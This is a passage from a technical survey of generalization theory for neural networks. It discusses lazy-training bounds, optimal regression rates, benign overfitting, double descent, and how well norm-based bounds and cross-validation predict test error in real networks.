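The rest of the argument resembles the regret proof for SGD. The comparison weights lie 2 ln T/γ from the initial weights in the separating direction, where T is the number of steps, and their training loss is at most 1/T. If the step size times T is of order n, the average training loss along the path is of order 1/(γ²n), and the Srebro inequality gives an average test loss of order L⁶/(γ²n), again up to logarithms. The required width is of order L¹⁶d/γ⁸, where d is the number of input entries.

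The table compares this result with earlier ones for full gradient descent. It includes two that Li and colleagues cite: a bound for two-layer ReLU networks by Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), and one for deep networks with smooth activations by Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2025). The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. The margin in Ji and Telgarsky's result is γ′.

| Result | Network | Width | Error bound |
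|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky | two-layer ReLU | 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²√n) |
| Lei and colleagues | two-layer ReLU | 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²n) |
| Chen and colleagues | deep ReLU | L²²/γ⁸ | exp(O(L))·√(m/n)/γ |
| Taheri and colleagues | deep, smooth | 1/γ^(6L+4) | exp(O(L))/(γ²n) |
| Li and colleagues | deep ReLU | L¹⁶d/γ⁸ | L⁶/(γ²n) |

Earlier lower bounds show that 1/(γ²n) is the best possible dependence on n and γ, up to logarithms. The bound still grows steeply with depth, since its factor of L⁶ is 729 for three layers. Extra layers therefore improve the bound only if they raise the margin enough to compensate. The initialisation limits how much they can raise it, because Li and colleagues use the doubling trick, which makes γ the margin of the last hidden layer's features alone.

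Li and colleagues state the margin assumption for the training examples. But their proof uses a class of networks centred on the comparison weights, and this class must be chosen independently of the data. The separating vector therefore cannot depend on the training set, so in effect the margin has to hold for the whole distribution.

Their experiment trained two-layer networks with 128 neurons on noisy 2-XOR data for 500 steps. The test error was about 0.15d²/n, both when they varied n with d fixed at 6 and when they varied d with n fixed at 64. This agrees with the predicted rate, although the networks were far narrower than the theorem requires. The results for d = 6 are weak evidence about new inputs, because only 64 distinct inputs exist and 64 random draws include about 63% of them. The experiment also does not test the dependence on depth.

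### Optimal rates for regression

In regression with noisy labels, the goal is to predict the average label at each input, with squared error close to the minimum possible given the noise. Zhou and colleagues studied this problem for deep ReLU networks, and *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* studied it for deep networks with smooth, bounded activations such as tanh. Both analyses need two assumptions in place of a margin or a positive λ₀.

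The first concerns the smoothness s of the target, on the scale introduced earlier, where the RKHS corresponds to s = 1. The second concerns how fast the eigenvalues μⱼ of the infinite-width kernel shrink. For some exponent ν between 0 and 1 and a constant c,

Σⱼ μⱼ/(μⱼ + ρ) ≤ cρ^(−ν) for every ρ > 0.

The sum roughly counts the eigenfunctions with eigenvalues above ρ. The condition always holds with ν = 1, and a smaller ν means the eigenvalues decay faster. For a two-layer ReLU network with inputs spread evenly over the sphere, ν is (d − 1)/d, which is 0.9 when inputs have d = 10 entries.

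If s + ν is greater than 1, both papers prove an excess squared error of order

n^(−s/(s+ν)),

up to logarithmic factors. This is the minimax rate, meaning that no method can guarantee a faster one for all targets and distributions that satisfy the two conditions. With s = ν = 1 it is 1/√n. For a smoother target with s = 2, it is n^(−2/3). It reaches 1/n only when ν = 0, for example when the kernel has finitely many nonzero eigenvalues.

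The stopping time produces this rate. Let t be the step size times the number of steps, with the loss averaged over examples. Longer training fits more of the target, which leaves an error of order t^(−s), but it also fits more noise, which adds an error of order t^ν/n. The two are equal at

t = n^(1/(s+ν)).

Gradient descent with a constant step size therefore stops after about n^(1/(s+ν)) steps. Both theorems set this number in advance, using exponents that are rarely known in practice. SGD takes smaller steps and needs more of them. The table gives the requirements when s = ν = 1, omitting logarithmic factors and smaller terms. C is a constant above 1 that depends on the activation.

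| Activation | Algorithm | Steps | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | gradient descent | √n | L¹⁴n^7.5 |
| ReLU | SGD | n | L²⁰n^7.5 |
| Smooth | gradient descent | √n | Cᴸd·n^2.5 |
| Smooth | SGD | n | Cᴸd·n³ |

These widths follow from how quickly the network's predictions diverge from those of the kernel method during training. For gradient descent, the squared difference between them is of order t⁴/m^(1/3) with ReLU and t⁴/m with smooth activations, ignoring the dependence on d and L. This difference must be smaller than the target error when training stops. A small λ₀ is not a problem here, because training stops before the components with the smallest eigenvalues matter.

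The papers cover only early stopping. With a million examples, s = ν = 1 and a step size of 0.2, gradient descent on the ReLU network stops after 1,000 steps, at t = 200. The eigenvalues of K/n add up to 1, so at most 200 of the million label patterns have eigenvalues of 1/200 or more. Training fits less than 63% of each of the other patterns. The theorem does not cover exact interpolation even with longer training, because it requires t to be at most n/(36 ln(8n/τ)), and by then gradient descent has fitted at most about 0.15% of the pattern with the smallest eigenvalue. The smooth-activation theorems have a similar limit.

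The explicit conditions on n also require large samples. For gradient descent with s = ν = 1 and a 5% failure probability, the optimal-rate result requires about 10¹¹ examples for ReLU networks and at least 4 × 10⁸ for smooth ones. The smooth-activation paper also includes a small experiment with five-dimensional inputs and network widths from 64 to 512. Wider networks came closer to the kernel method in both their predictions and their test error.

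El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks*, reach the same stopping time and rate for two-layer ReLU networks with biases, which they need for the regression component of a nested optimisation problem. Their proof still requires a lower limit on λ₀, which they show holds with high probability. They replace the network by zero in the rare cases where it might leave the lazy regime, which turns a high-probability bound into a bound on the expected error. They tested targets with two input entries and smoothness of about 0.70, 0.83 and 0.97, for which the theory predicts errors falling as n to the power −0.51, −0.56 and −0.59. The measured curves followed these slopes from 100 to 25,600 examples. The test is indirect, because the curves show progress on the outer problem after subtracting a constant for the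 terms that do not depend on n. They also stop training early and leave a precise account of exact interpolation out of scope.

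## Noisy labels and the gap between the norm bound and the true error

Fitting noisy labels exactly requires a large change in the weights, just as fitting random labels does. With independent noise of variance σ², the square of the bound's main term averages at least 4σ², regardless of the number of examples. The squared error of the minimum-norm solution can still approach σ², the lowest value any method can reach. Since 2018, researchers have disputed whether a bound based on the norm can explain this low error.

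### What noise adds to the norm

Suppose each label is yᵢ = g(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where the εᵢ are independent with mean zero and variance σ². (In this section σ is a noise level, not an activation function, and the initial output is zero.) The cross terms between g and the noise average to zero, so

E[B²] = g(X)ᵀK⁻¹g(X) + σ² trace K⁻¹,

where g(X) holds the values of g on the training inputs. The first term stays below a fixed limit if g has a finite RKHS norm, but the noise term has no such limit. By the trace inequality used earlier for random labels, it is at least 2σ²n for the ReLU kernel and inputs of unit length. The square of the main term, 2B²/n, therefore averages at least 4σ². The same floor holds for every other kernel.

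The main term bounds losses such as the capped absolute error, so it is fair to compare it with absolute error. The main term's root-mean-square value is at least 2σ, while a predictor that equals g exactly has a mean absolute error of about 0.8σ under Gaussian noise. At σ = 0.5 the main term reaches 1 and the bound is vacuous.

Flipped class labels have a similar effect. If each label of ±1 flips with probability s, the noise variance is 4s(1 − s), and the square of the main term averages at least 16s(1 − s). Flipping 1.6% of the labels is enough to raise the main term to 0.5, the error rate of random guessing, and flipping 6.7% is enough to raise it to 1.

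Noise adds more than this floor when some training inputs are close together. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the nearest neighbour of a typical input lies at an angle of order n^(−1/(d−1)). The squared norm needed to give two neighbours different labels is inversely proportional to that angle, so the noise term grows roughly as n × n^(1/(d−1)). With d = 10, a thousand times more data roughly doubles the noise term's contribution to 2B²/n. For fixed d, the bound therefore slowly gets worse as n grows.

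Bartlett and Long (2020) point out in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* that independent label noise makes the two-layer theorem of Arora and colleagues vacuous. They add that with a constant level of noise, Cao and Gu's bound for deep networks stays at least a constant above the lowest possible error.

### Benign overfitting

Overfitting is benign when a model fits noisy training labels exactly and its test error still approaches the lowest possible value. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows that this happens for the minimum-norm solution only if the number of directions in which the data vary that are unimportant for prediction is much larger than the number of training examples.

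An example from Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, shows why. Each input has a few signal features with variance 1, which determine the label apart from noise, and a huge number of "junk" features, which have nothing to do with it. All the features are independent Gaussians. The junk features are individually tiny, but their variances add up to a number J. As their number grows, the junk parts of any two inputs become perpendicular, while the squared length of each junk part approaches J. The kernel matrix is then

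K = SSᵀ + J·I,

where the rows of S are the signal features and I is the identity matrix. This is the matrix of ridge regression on the signal features with penalty J. The minimum-norm solution therefore gives the signal features the weights that ridge regression would give them. It uses the junk features to fit whatever error remains on each training example. A new input has junk features perpendicular to all of these, so the stored noise does not affect its prediction.

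With n = 10,000 training examples, ten signal features, J = 100, a noise variance of σ² = 1 and a true weight vector of length 1, the expected squared error on new labels is about 1.001, against a minimum of 1. The squared norm of the solution is about 101, nearly all of it from fitting noise, and the square of the bound's main term is about 4.4. If J grows with n, but more slowly, the error approaches σ² and the square of the main term approaches 4σ². The bound therefore fails to explain the result in this example because of a factor of 4, without which the norm would give almost exactly the right error.

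For Gaussian features in general, the directions of the data can be divided into k leading ones and a tail. Let T be the sum of the variances in the tail, and let R be T² divided by the sum of the squared variances, which is roughly the number of directions in the tail. Three conditions are together sufficient for overfitting to be benign: k is much smaller than n, R is much larger than n, and T times the squared length of the true weight vector is much smaller than n. In the junk-feature example, R is the number of junk features.

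A kernel whose eigenvalues follow a fixed power law fails this test. If the j-th eigenvalue is j^(−a) with a > 1, R is about k(2a − 1)/(a − 1)², a constant multiple of k, so k cannot be much smaller than n while R is much larger than n. A related result in the abstract of the 2019 paper is that overfitting is benign for a much narrower range of distributions when the data have infinitely many dimensions than when they have a finite number that grows faster than n.

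### Norms that grow too fast

The dispute about norm bounds began with kernel methods. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, proved that with noisy class labels and a Gaussian kernel, the norm of an overfitted solution exceeds

A exp(C n^(1/d))

with high probability, for some positive constants A and C. The result covers every function in the RKHS that classifies all the training examples correctly, with signed scores above a fixed threshold on a fixed share of them. It therefore applies whatever the training algorithm. In the proof, a ball of radius ρ in this RKHS can fit noise on only about (log ρ)ᵈ examples, so ρ has to grow almost exponentially. Most bounds for kernel methods are a power of the norm divided by a power of n, and these diverge.

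The theorem also holds for other smooth kernels, such as inverse multiquadrics, but not for the Laplacian kernel, which has a kink where its two inputs coincide. The ReLU tangent kernel has a similar kink, and by the estimate above its norm grows only polynomially. Even for Gaussian kernels, the exponent can grow very slowly. With 50 input entries, n^(1/50) rises from 1.15 to 1.32 as the number of examples n goes from a thousand to a million.

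The experiments give more direct evidence of the gap between the norm bound and the true error. On an artificial dataset with two well-separated classes, randomising 1% of the labels raised the norm more than tenfold, while the test error stayed near its minimum. On TIMIT, a speech dataset that is already noisy, randomising another 10% hardly changed the norm. Adding label noise to TIMIT and MNIST raised the test error about as much as it would for an optimal classifier. To fit MNIST, Gaussian kernels needed 20 passes over the data with the true labels and 873 with random ones, while Laplacian kernels needed 4 and 7. Yet the two kernels had very similar test errors, with or without added noise.

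Belkin and colleagues concluded that the theory of kernel methods should stop relying on norms. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) interprets their results similarly, attributing good predictions to the structure of the particular kernel. Belkin's group also identified a problem for any bound that starts from zero training error. If 80% of the labels in a two-class problem are random, the best possible error is 40% and guessing gives 50%, so a useful bound must fall between the two, and an extra factor of 2 would push it above 50%.

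### Doubts about uniform convergence

The Rademacher bound is an example of uniform convergence, because it covers every function in a class at once. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) questioned this approach. They trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, without adding label noise, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. As the training set size n grew, the test error fell as n^(−0.43), but the distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4. Two existing bounds grew as n^0.68. The bounds scaled better with n when each training step used a larger batch of examples.

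A distance that grows as n^0.4 falls only as n^(−0.1) when divided by √n, so a main term proportional to this ratio would need about a thousand times more data to halve. These networks were not in the lazy regime, so this calculation is only a rough guide to the bound for linearised networks, but it shows that a growing norm can be a problem even with clean labels.

Their theoretical result concerns two-sided uniform convergence, which bounds the gap between training and test error in either direction. They constructed three examples, including a linear classifier and a wide ReLU network, in which gradient descent always reaches a test error of at most a small number e. Even if the class contains only the classifiers that gradient descent produces, the best two-sided bound is larger than 1 − e.

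Zhou and colleagues proved a similar result for the junk-feature model. The case without signal features, where the labels are pure noise, shows how it works. Reversing the sign of every junk feature in the training set gives an equally likely training set. The minimum-norm solution for the reversed set predicts −yᵢ on each original example, so its squared error on the original set averages 4σ², while its test error is close to σ². Because both training sets are typical, no choice of the class of predictors can exclude this gap of about 3σ².

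In this example the model has low test error but high error on one unrepresentative training set. A guarantee of low test error only has to exclude models with low training error and high test error, as Bartlett and Long also observed. The two-sided results therefore do not rule out a one-sided bound, although the usual proofs of uniform convergence bound the gap between training and test error in both directions.

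Bartlett and Long proved a result about guarantees of low error. They considered bounds on the excess squared error (the error above the noise level) that depend only on the learned weights, the number of examples and the failure probability, as a function of B and n does. These bounds must hold for all distributions with light enough tails, and must not grow by more than a constant factor when the number of examples increases by up to a factor of two. For every such bound, there are distributions with Gaussian inputs where the minimum-norm solution has an excess error of at most order 1/√n, but for most sample sizes the bound exceeds a positive constant at least half the time.

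The proof compares two ways of generating training data. In the first, the inputs come from a continuous distribution, so a test input never repeats a training input and overfitting is benign. In the second, all training and test inputs come from a list drawn beforehand, which is a constant factor longer than the training set. Many test inputs then repeat training inputs, and on those the solution reproduces the noise in the training labels, which doubles the squared error from σ² to 2σ². After averaging the labels of repeated inputs, the training data have the same distribution in both cases, and so do the learned weights. A bound based on the weights has to be large enough to cover the error in the second case, so it is too large for the first.

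### Bounds for exact fits only

Zhou and colleagues had already proposed a way round the earlier objections, which is to apply uniform convergence only to functions that fit the training data exactly. In their model, a ball large enough to contain the minimum-norm solution also contains functions whose training and test errors differ by an amount that grows without limit. But the exact fits in the ball all predict well. If the ball's radius is c times the minimum norm, with c at least 1, the worst exact fit in it has an expected squared error that approaches

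c²σ².

At the minimum norm itself this is σ², the noise level. A norm 10% above the minimum costs at most 21% in error.

The formula follows from splitting an exact fit, as before, into the minimum-norm solution and a component v. Moving a signal weight by 1 changes n training outputs by about 1 each, and cancelling these changes with junk features takes a squared length of about n/J. Therefore v can add about J/n to the test error per unit of its squared length. The minimum squared norm is about σ²n/J, so v has a squared length of at most (c² − 1)σ²n/J. It adds at most (c² − 1)σ² to the test error, for a total of c²σ².

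A bound of this kind needs exactly the right constant. The inequality of Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari from the previous section also uses the training error, but Zhou's group put its constant at 200,000, multiplied by (ln n)³.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved the sharp version for linear regression with Gaussian features of any covariance and Gaussian noise. With high probability, every exact fit with a norm of at most B has a squared test error of at most

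(1 + γ) B² V/n,

where V is the mean squared length of the feature vectors and γ, which is not a margin here, shrinks towards zero. The radius B must be at least the length of the true weight vector. Since trace K/n is an estimate of V, this is the square of the earlier main term without its factor of 4.

They also bounded the norm. If the leading directions are few and the tail is large enough, the minimum norm is at most about

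‖w*‖ + σ√(n/T),

where w* is the true weight vector and T is the total variance of the tail. In a refined version of the error bound, T replaces V. Substituting the norm gives a test error of at most about (σ + ‖w*‖√(T/n))², which approaches σ² under the conditions for benign overfitting above. The norm needed to memorise the noise is exactly offset by how little the tail directions affect new predictions.

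Koehler and colleagues explain why this does not contradict Bartlett and Long. The bounds that Bartlett and Long rule out do not depend on the training error. When all the inputs come from a list, some appear twice in the training set with different noisy labels, so no function can fit the data exactly. A bound that applies only to exact fits need not hold in that case. The 2021 result also bounds the total error, not the excess error above σ².

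This counters the claim that norm-based bounds can never explain benign overfitting, but only for Gaussian features. γ also shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows. The proof's constant in γ is at most 66. Using 66 and a 5% failure probability, and ignoring the terms that depend on the covariance, γ falls to 1 at about 13,000 examples and to 0.1 at about 1.3 million.

Koehler's group expected a similar result to hold for other distributions. Gradient features are not Gaussian, since they are a fixed nonlinear function of a few input entries. However, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that for solutions that minimise the sum of absolute weights, benign overfitting can depend on whether the data are Gaussian.

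### The linearised network in high dimensions

Exact calculations avoid the problem of constants, because they give the error of the minimum-norm solution itself. *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Zhong, 2022) calculates this error for a linearised two-layer network in which training changes only the inner weights. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, and both d and n are large. Once the number of weights p = md exceeds n by a factor of some power of log p, the network can fit any labels, and its test error is close to that of the infinite-width kernel. Ignoring logarithms, this takes only about n/d neurons. However, the result is for the linearised network, and a trained network of that width need not stay near its linearisation.

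The power series for the ReLU kernel, z/4 + z²/(2π) + … with z = x·x′, shows what happens next. In high dimensions, two different inputs are nearly perpendicular, so z is of order 1/√d and its higher powers are tiny. When an input is paired with itself, z = 1 and every power counts. If n is much smaller than d², the kernel matrix is therefore approximately

K ≈ ¼XXᵀ + ¼I,

where X has the unit-length inputs as rows. The terms beyond z contribute almost nothing except a constant on the diagonal, where it acts like a ridge penalty. Montanari and Zhong call it "self-induced" regularisation. The linearised network fits every noisy label exactly, but away from the training inputs its predictions match those of linear ridge regression with a penalty of 1, which does not fit them exactly. The high-degree terms play the part of the junk features.

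For a linear target, the error depends only on the ratio n/d and the noise. The same approximation of K also gives the norm, so we can compare it with the error. The table uses a target with a mean square of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, as in one of the paper's experiments.

| n/d | Squared error on new labels | Square of the main term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 4.29 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 3.15 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 2.54 |
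| 100 | 0.25 | 2.06 |
| Limit | 0.25 | 2.00 |

The error falls to the noise level, so overfitting is benign. The square of the norm bound's main term falls to 8σ², twice the lower limit given by the trace inequality. Most eigenvalues of K equal 1/4, while a few large ones make up half of its trace, and this spread increases the norm needed to fit the noise.

The gap between the norm bound and the true error widens with more data. If n is much larger than d^ℓ but much smaller than d^(ℓ+1), for a whole number ℓ, the network behaves like ridge regression on polynomials of degree up to ℓ. The ridge penalty is the sum of the remaining coefficients in the kernel's series. For the ReLU, it falls from 0.25 to 0.091 once n passes d², because the network can then learn quadratic functions and the z² term no longer contributes to the penalty. Noise then adds about 11σ²n to the squared norm, and the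 square of the bound's main term cannot fall below about 22σ². Once n passes d⁴, this lower limit is about 31σ².

Benign overfitting here also depends on the target, because the minimum-norm solution misses every component of degree higher than ℓ. Montanari and Zhong tested a target in 20 dimensions whose linear, quadratic and fourth-degree parts accounted for 40%, 40% and 20% of its variance. The test error stayed well above zero with several hundred examples or more, since d³ is already 8,000.

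### Double descent

In the same experiment, the test error rose sharply where the number of weights was close to the number of examples, and fell again as the network widened. This pattern is called double descent: as a model grows, its test error first falls, then rises sharply near the size at which it can just fit the training data, and then falls again.

Near that threshold, a model has almost no choice of exact fit and has to accept whatever the noise dictates. Zhou and colleagues calculated the error of the best exact fit in Gaussian linear regression, chosen with full knowledge of the true weights and the covariance. Its expected squared error is

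σ² (p − 1)/(p − 1 − n).

With 100 examples, this is 12.1σ² for 110 weights, 2.01σ² for 200 and 1.10σ² for 1,100. No algorithm that fits the labels exactly can do better, so benign overfitting requires p to be much larger than n.

In *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced the number of weights with the squared norm of the solution. They studied linear regression and random feature models, so their results do not directly cover the tangent kernel. Their main example uses n = 100, σ² = 0.01, and kernel eigenvalues that fall as j^(−1.5).

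As the number of features p approaches the number of examples n from below, the norm and the error both grow without limit. Both fall as p increases beyond n. A plot of the error against the norm therefore has no second descent. Models with p < n follow the classical U-shaped curve, while for models with p > n the error rises almost linearly with the norm.

The line is straight because the squared norm and the test error depend on p through the same factor, p/(p − n). For the minimum-norm solution with p > n, the expected squared norm is its infinite-width value multiplied by this factor. With 100 examples, the factor is 11 for 110 features, 2 for 200 and 1.01 for 10,000. When only p changes, the test error is a constant plus a fixed positive multiple of the squared norm, so a smaller norm means a smaller error in this range.

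The slope is much smaller than the norm bound suggests. In the example above, it is about 0.004, while the coefficient of B² in the square of the main term is about 0.10. The sharp coefficient V/n from Koehler's group is still larger than the slope, at 0.026. The group notes that its basic bound is loose when the eigenvalues shrink quickly.

The line also levels off above the noise level. For eigenvalues that fall as j^(−a), the infinite-width formula implies that fitting noise adds about (a − 1)σ² to the error, however large n is. In this example that is half the noise variance. For the ReLU kernel and inputs spread over a sphere, a is d/(d − 1), so the estimated extra error is σ²/(d − 1), or 11% of the noise variance for d = 10. Exact fitting is therefore not benign in the strict sense, but it adds little error, while the norm bound grows without limit.

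Two models with the same norm can have different errors. In the random feature model, each norm above a certain level occurs twice, once with fewer features than examples and once with more. Wang and colleagues found that the larger model always had the lower error. They present this as a general advantage of large models, but their formula for linear regression with uncorrelated features of equal variance gives the opposite order. In that regression, the number of weights stays at 500 and the number of examples varies. With a true squared norm of 10 and a noise variance of 1, a solution with a squared norm of 20 has an excess error of 10 if there are more examples than weights, and 11.7 if there are fewer. The second error is higher because that solution is fitted to fewer examples.

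In the same linear example, the error first falls and then rises as the norm grows. With very few training examples, the solution is close to zero and its excess error is close to 10. With more examples, the squared norm grows to 9 and the excess error falls to 5.3, because the solution is learning the target. Beyond that point, the extra norm comes mostly from noise and the error rises.

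## How well the norm predicts error in real networks

On kernels computed from real image networks, the norm of the solution grows with more data while the test error falls, so the norm wrongly predicts that more data increases the error. Cross-validation, which uses the same kernel matrix and labels, closely predicts the error of these linearised networks. A further problem is that many networks move far from their initial weights during training, and their gradient features change along the way.

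### Predicting each label from the others

Leave-one-out cross-validation removes one training example, fits the model to the rest and measures the error on the example it left out. It does this for every example and averages the squared errors. For the minimum-norm solution, a formula gives this average without n separate fits.

Suppose the initial output is zero, and let ŷᵢ be the prediction at xᵢ of the fit to the other n − 1 examples. If we change the label of xᵢ to ŷᵢ, this fit matches all n labels. It is also still the shortest fit, because an extra constraint cannot make the shortest solution shorter. Since it is a weighted sum of the other examples' gradient features, the coefficient of xᵢ must be zero:

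(K⁻¹y)ᵢ − (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) = 0.

The leave-one-out error is therefore exactly

yᵢ − ŷᵢ = (K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ.

For the two inputs at 60 degrees with equal labels, K⁻¹ has 2.25 on its diagonal and both entries of K⁻¹y are 1.5, so each error is 1.5/2.25 = 2/3. Computing the error directly gives the same value, because a fit to one input with label 1 predicts 1/3 at the other. With opposite labels, the errors have size 4/3.

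Generalised cross-validation, which Craven and Wahba introduced in 1978, replaces each diagonal entry (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ by the average of all n. This gives a formula that we can compare with the squared norm:

- Squared norm: yᵀK⁻¹y
- Generalised cross-validation: n yᵀK⁻²y / (trace K⁻¹)²

The numerator of the second formula divides each squared projection (vᵢ·y)² by λᵢ² instead of λᵢ, so patterns with small eigenvalues count for more. The denominator compensates for this using trace K⁻¹, which is the average squared norm for random ±1 labels. Cross-validation therefore measures how hard the labels are to fit relative to random labels on the same inputs. For random ±1 labels, the estimate averages at least 1, which is the squared error of always predicting zero. Multiplying the kernel by a constant changes the squared norm but not the estimate.

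The averaging step is safe only if the diagonal entries of K⁻¹ are similar. Take 1,000 training inputs with perpendicular gradient features, 999 of squared length 1/2 and one of squared length 0.0001, as in the earlier example of a harmless outlier. No example helps to predict another, so with labels of ±1 the exact leave-one-out estimate is 1. The generalised version gives about 695, because the outlier dominates both sums.

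### Kernels from large image networks

In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) tested both the norm-based predictor and the cross-validation formula on the empirical tangent kernels of residual networks with 18 to 101 layers. One network had random weights, and the others were pretrained on ImageNet and given a new random output layer. For each kernel, they fitted ridge regressions with many combinations of sample size n and penalty ρ, and compared the measured squared test error with each formula's prediction from the training data. The cross-validation formula used K + ρI in place of K. The norm-based predictor was the solution's norm divided by √n, which is the main term of the Rademacher bound up to a constant.

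The table gives each predictor's correlation with test error. It also shows how test error and each predictor scaled with the sample size n, as a power of n, when the penalty was tuned for each n. Flowers-102 was too small for the scaling test.

| Dataset and network | Correlation, cross-validation | Correlation, norm | Power of n, test error | Power of n, cross-validation | Power of n, norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
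| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18, random weights | 0.996 | −0.584 | −0.166 | −0.192 | +0.121 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, pretrained | 0.999 | −0.641 | −0.162 | −0.182 | +0.044 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34, pretrained | 0.996 | −0.507 | −0.124 | −0.124 | +0.166 |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50, pretrained | 0.999 | −0.786 | – | – | – |
| Food-101, ResNet-101, pretrained | 0.979 | −0.483 | −0.099 | −0.085 | +0.188 |

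The norm correlates negatively with test error in every row, although the bound suggests a positive correlation. The penalty could explain part of this, since a strong penalty reduces the norm and can also worsen the fit. But without a penalty, B/√n for the randomly initialised ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST still rose with the number of examples while the test error of the minimum-norm solution fell. The other datasets and networks showed the same pattern.

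These results are consistent with the experiments on true and random labels, where the norm and the error did rise together. Those experiments changed the labels on a fixed set of inputs, whereas these use only true labels and vary the number of inputs.

A third predictor used the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix and two constants that Wei and colleagues fitted to the observed errors. Its correlations ranged from 0.08 on Fashion-MNIST to 0.977 on CIFAR-10, so the eigenvalues alone do not reliably predict error either. Cross-validation needed no fitted constants, and more than 90% of its predictions were within 0.09 of the true error in both absolute and relative terms.

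Wei and colleagues also proved that generalised cross-validation is accurate when the kernel matrix obeys a certain law from random matrix theory. Mathematicians have proved this law for features that are linear functions of independent random variables, which gradient features are not, so the law is only an assumption for real networks. The guarantee weakens in inverse proportion to the penalty and does not cover exact interpolation. In the experiments, the predictions were nearly perfect for large penalties and slightly off for small ones.

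### Why the norm grows on clean data

Label noise would make the norm grow, but it is unlikely to explain the growth on CIFAR-10, where less than 1% of the labels are wrong. The norm also grows when the target function is too rough for the kernel. Wei and colleagues showed that these two cases are hard to tell apart in high dimensions, because any regression problem with noisy labels is the limit of noiseless problems in which the noise is an extra feature with a tiny scale and a huge weight.

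They modelled the roughness with two power laws. The kernel's eigenvalues over the input distribution shrink as j^(−1−a), and the squared weights of the target along the corresponding directions in feature space change as j^(−b). If b is below 1, these squared weights have an infinite sum and the target has no finite RKHS norm. As the penalty goes to zero, their formulas imply that

- the squared norm for the true labels grows as n^(1−b),
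- the squared norm for random labels grows as n^(1+a), and
- the squared test error falls as n^(−(a+b)).

The next table applies these formulas to the exponents that they estimated from data.

| Kernel | Power of n, B² for true labels | Power of n, B² for random labels | Predicted fall in error | Measured fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random weights | 1.47 | 1.54 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
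| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 1.09 | 1.27 | 0.181 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-100, random weights | 1.47 | 1.48 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 1.13 | 1.26 | 0.128 | 0.124 |

In all four cases the squared norm for the true labels grows faster than n, so the bound's main term gets worse with more data. It grows more slowly than the squared norm for random labels, and the ratio of the two falls as n^(−(a+b)), at the same rate as the error. The norm is therefore informative about the error on these datasets, but only when compared with the norm for random labels on the same inputs. The Rademacher bound includes no such comparison, since it multiplies B² by the trace of K, which for the ReLU kernel does not depend on how the inputs are arranged.

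By contrast, Marreddy and Liu had found that in batches of 100 CIFAR-10 images, the patterns with the smallest eigenvalues added almost nothing to the norm of the labels. That result evidently does not hold with thousands of images and different networks. A likely reason is that larger samples contain closer pairs of images from different classes.

### How far trained networks move

The lazy theory predicts that the distance between the initial and trained weights hardly depends on the width m. Bounds based on this distance also apply outside the lazy regime, but many include a term or factor of √m, which makes them vacuous for wide networks.

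Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, measured the same displacement with a path-norm. For a two-layer network with one output it is

Σᵣ |uᵣ| ‖wᵣ − wᵣ(0)‖,

where uᵣ is the outer weight of neuron r, including any scaling factor, and wᵣ(0) is its initial inner weight vector. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the path-norm is at most the length of the vector of outer weights times the total (Frobenius) distance that the inner weights move. With outer weights of ±1/√m, it equals the total distance if all neurons move equally far. If a single neuron does all the moving, it is smaller by a factor of √m, or 100 for 10,000 neurons.

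For inputs of unit length, Lei and Xie bound the Rademacher complexity by a constant times the path-norm divided by √n, times a factor that grows only logarithmically with the width, plus a term for the initial neurons. The proof sorts neurons by how far they moved. It directly bounds the contribution of those that hardly moved and groups the rest into shells, each at twice the distance of the one before. The proof does not require a fixed kernel or a nearly linear network.

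The experiments used two-layer ReLU networks trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, with 13,007 training images, and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, with 10,000. Widths ranged from 64 neurons to 262,144 for MNIST and 131,072 for CIFAR-10, and each run was repeated with five random seeds. The widest network had about 268 million inner weights. On MNIST, the path-norm of the displacement hardly changed with width, as the lazy theory predicts for the total distance, and was far smaller than the path-norm of the weights themselves. When the new bound and about seven earlier ones were evaluated with all constants included, only the new bound stayed below 1 in every setting.

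A bound below 1 is a modest result, since guessing gives an error of about 0.5. The bound also covers only the gap between training and test loss. The networks did not fit their training data exactly, because training stopped once the training error was below 0.1 or after a fixed number of passes.

The bound also depends on the scale of the initial weights. It allows any outer weights up to a given length, so its term for the initial neurons has to cover a random feature model. With outer weights of total length 1 and inner weights of standard deviation κ, that term is about κ√(m/(2n)). For the widest MNIST network it would be about 3.2 at κ = 1, the scale common in the theory of lazy training, but Lei and Xie started from much smaller inner weights.

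They did not vary the number of examples. The best measurement of that effect is still Nagarajan and Kolter's, in which the distance grew with the training set. So the distance seems to predict error well as networks get wider but poorly as datasets get larger, and the same is true of the norm in the linearised networks of Wei and colleagues.

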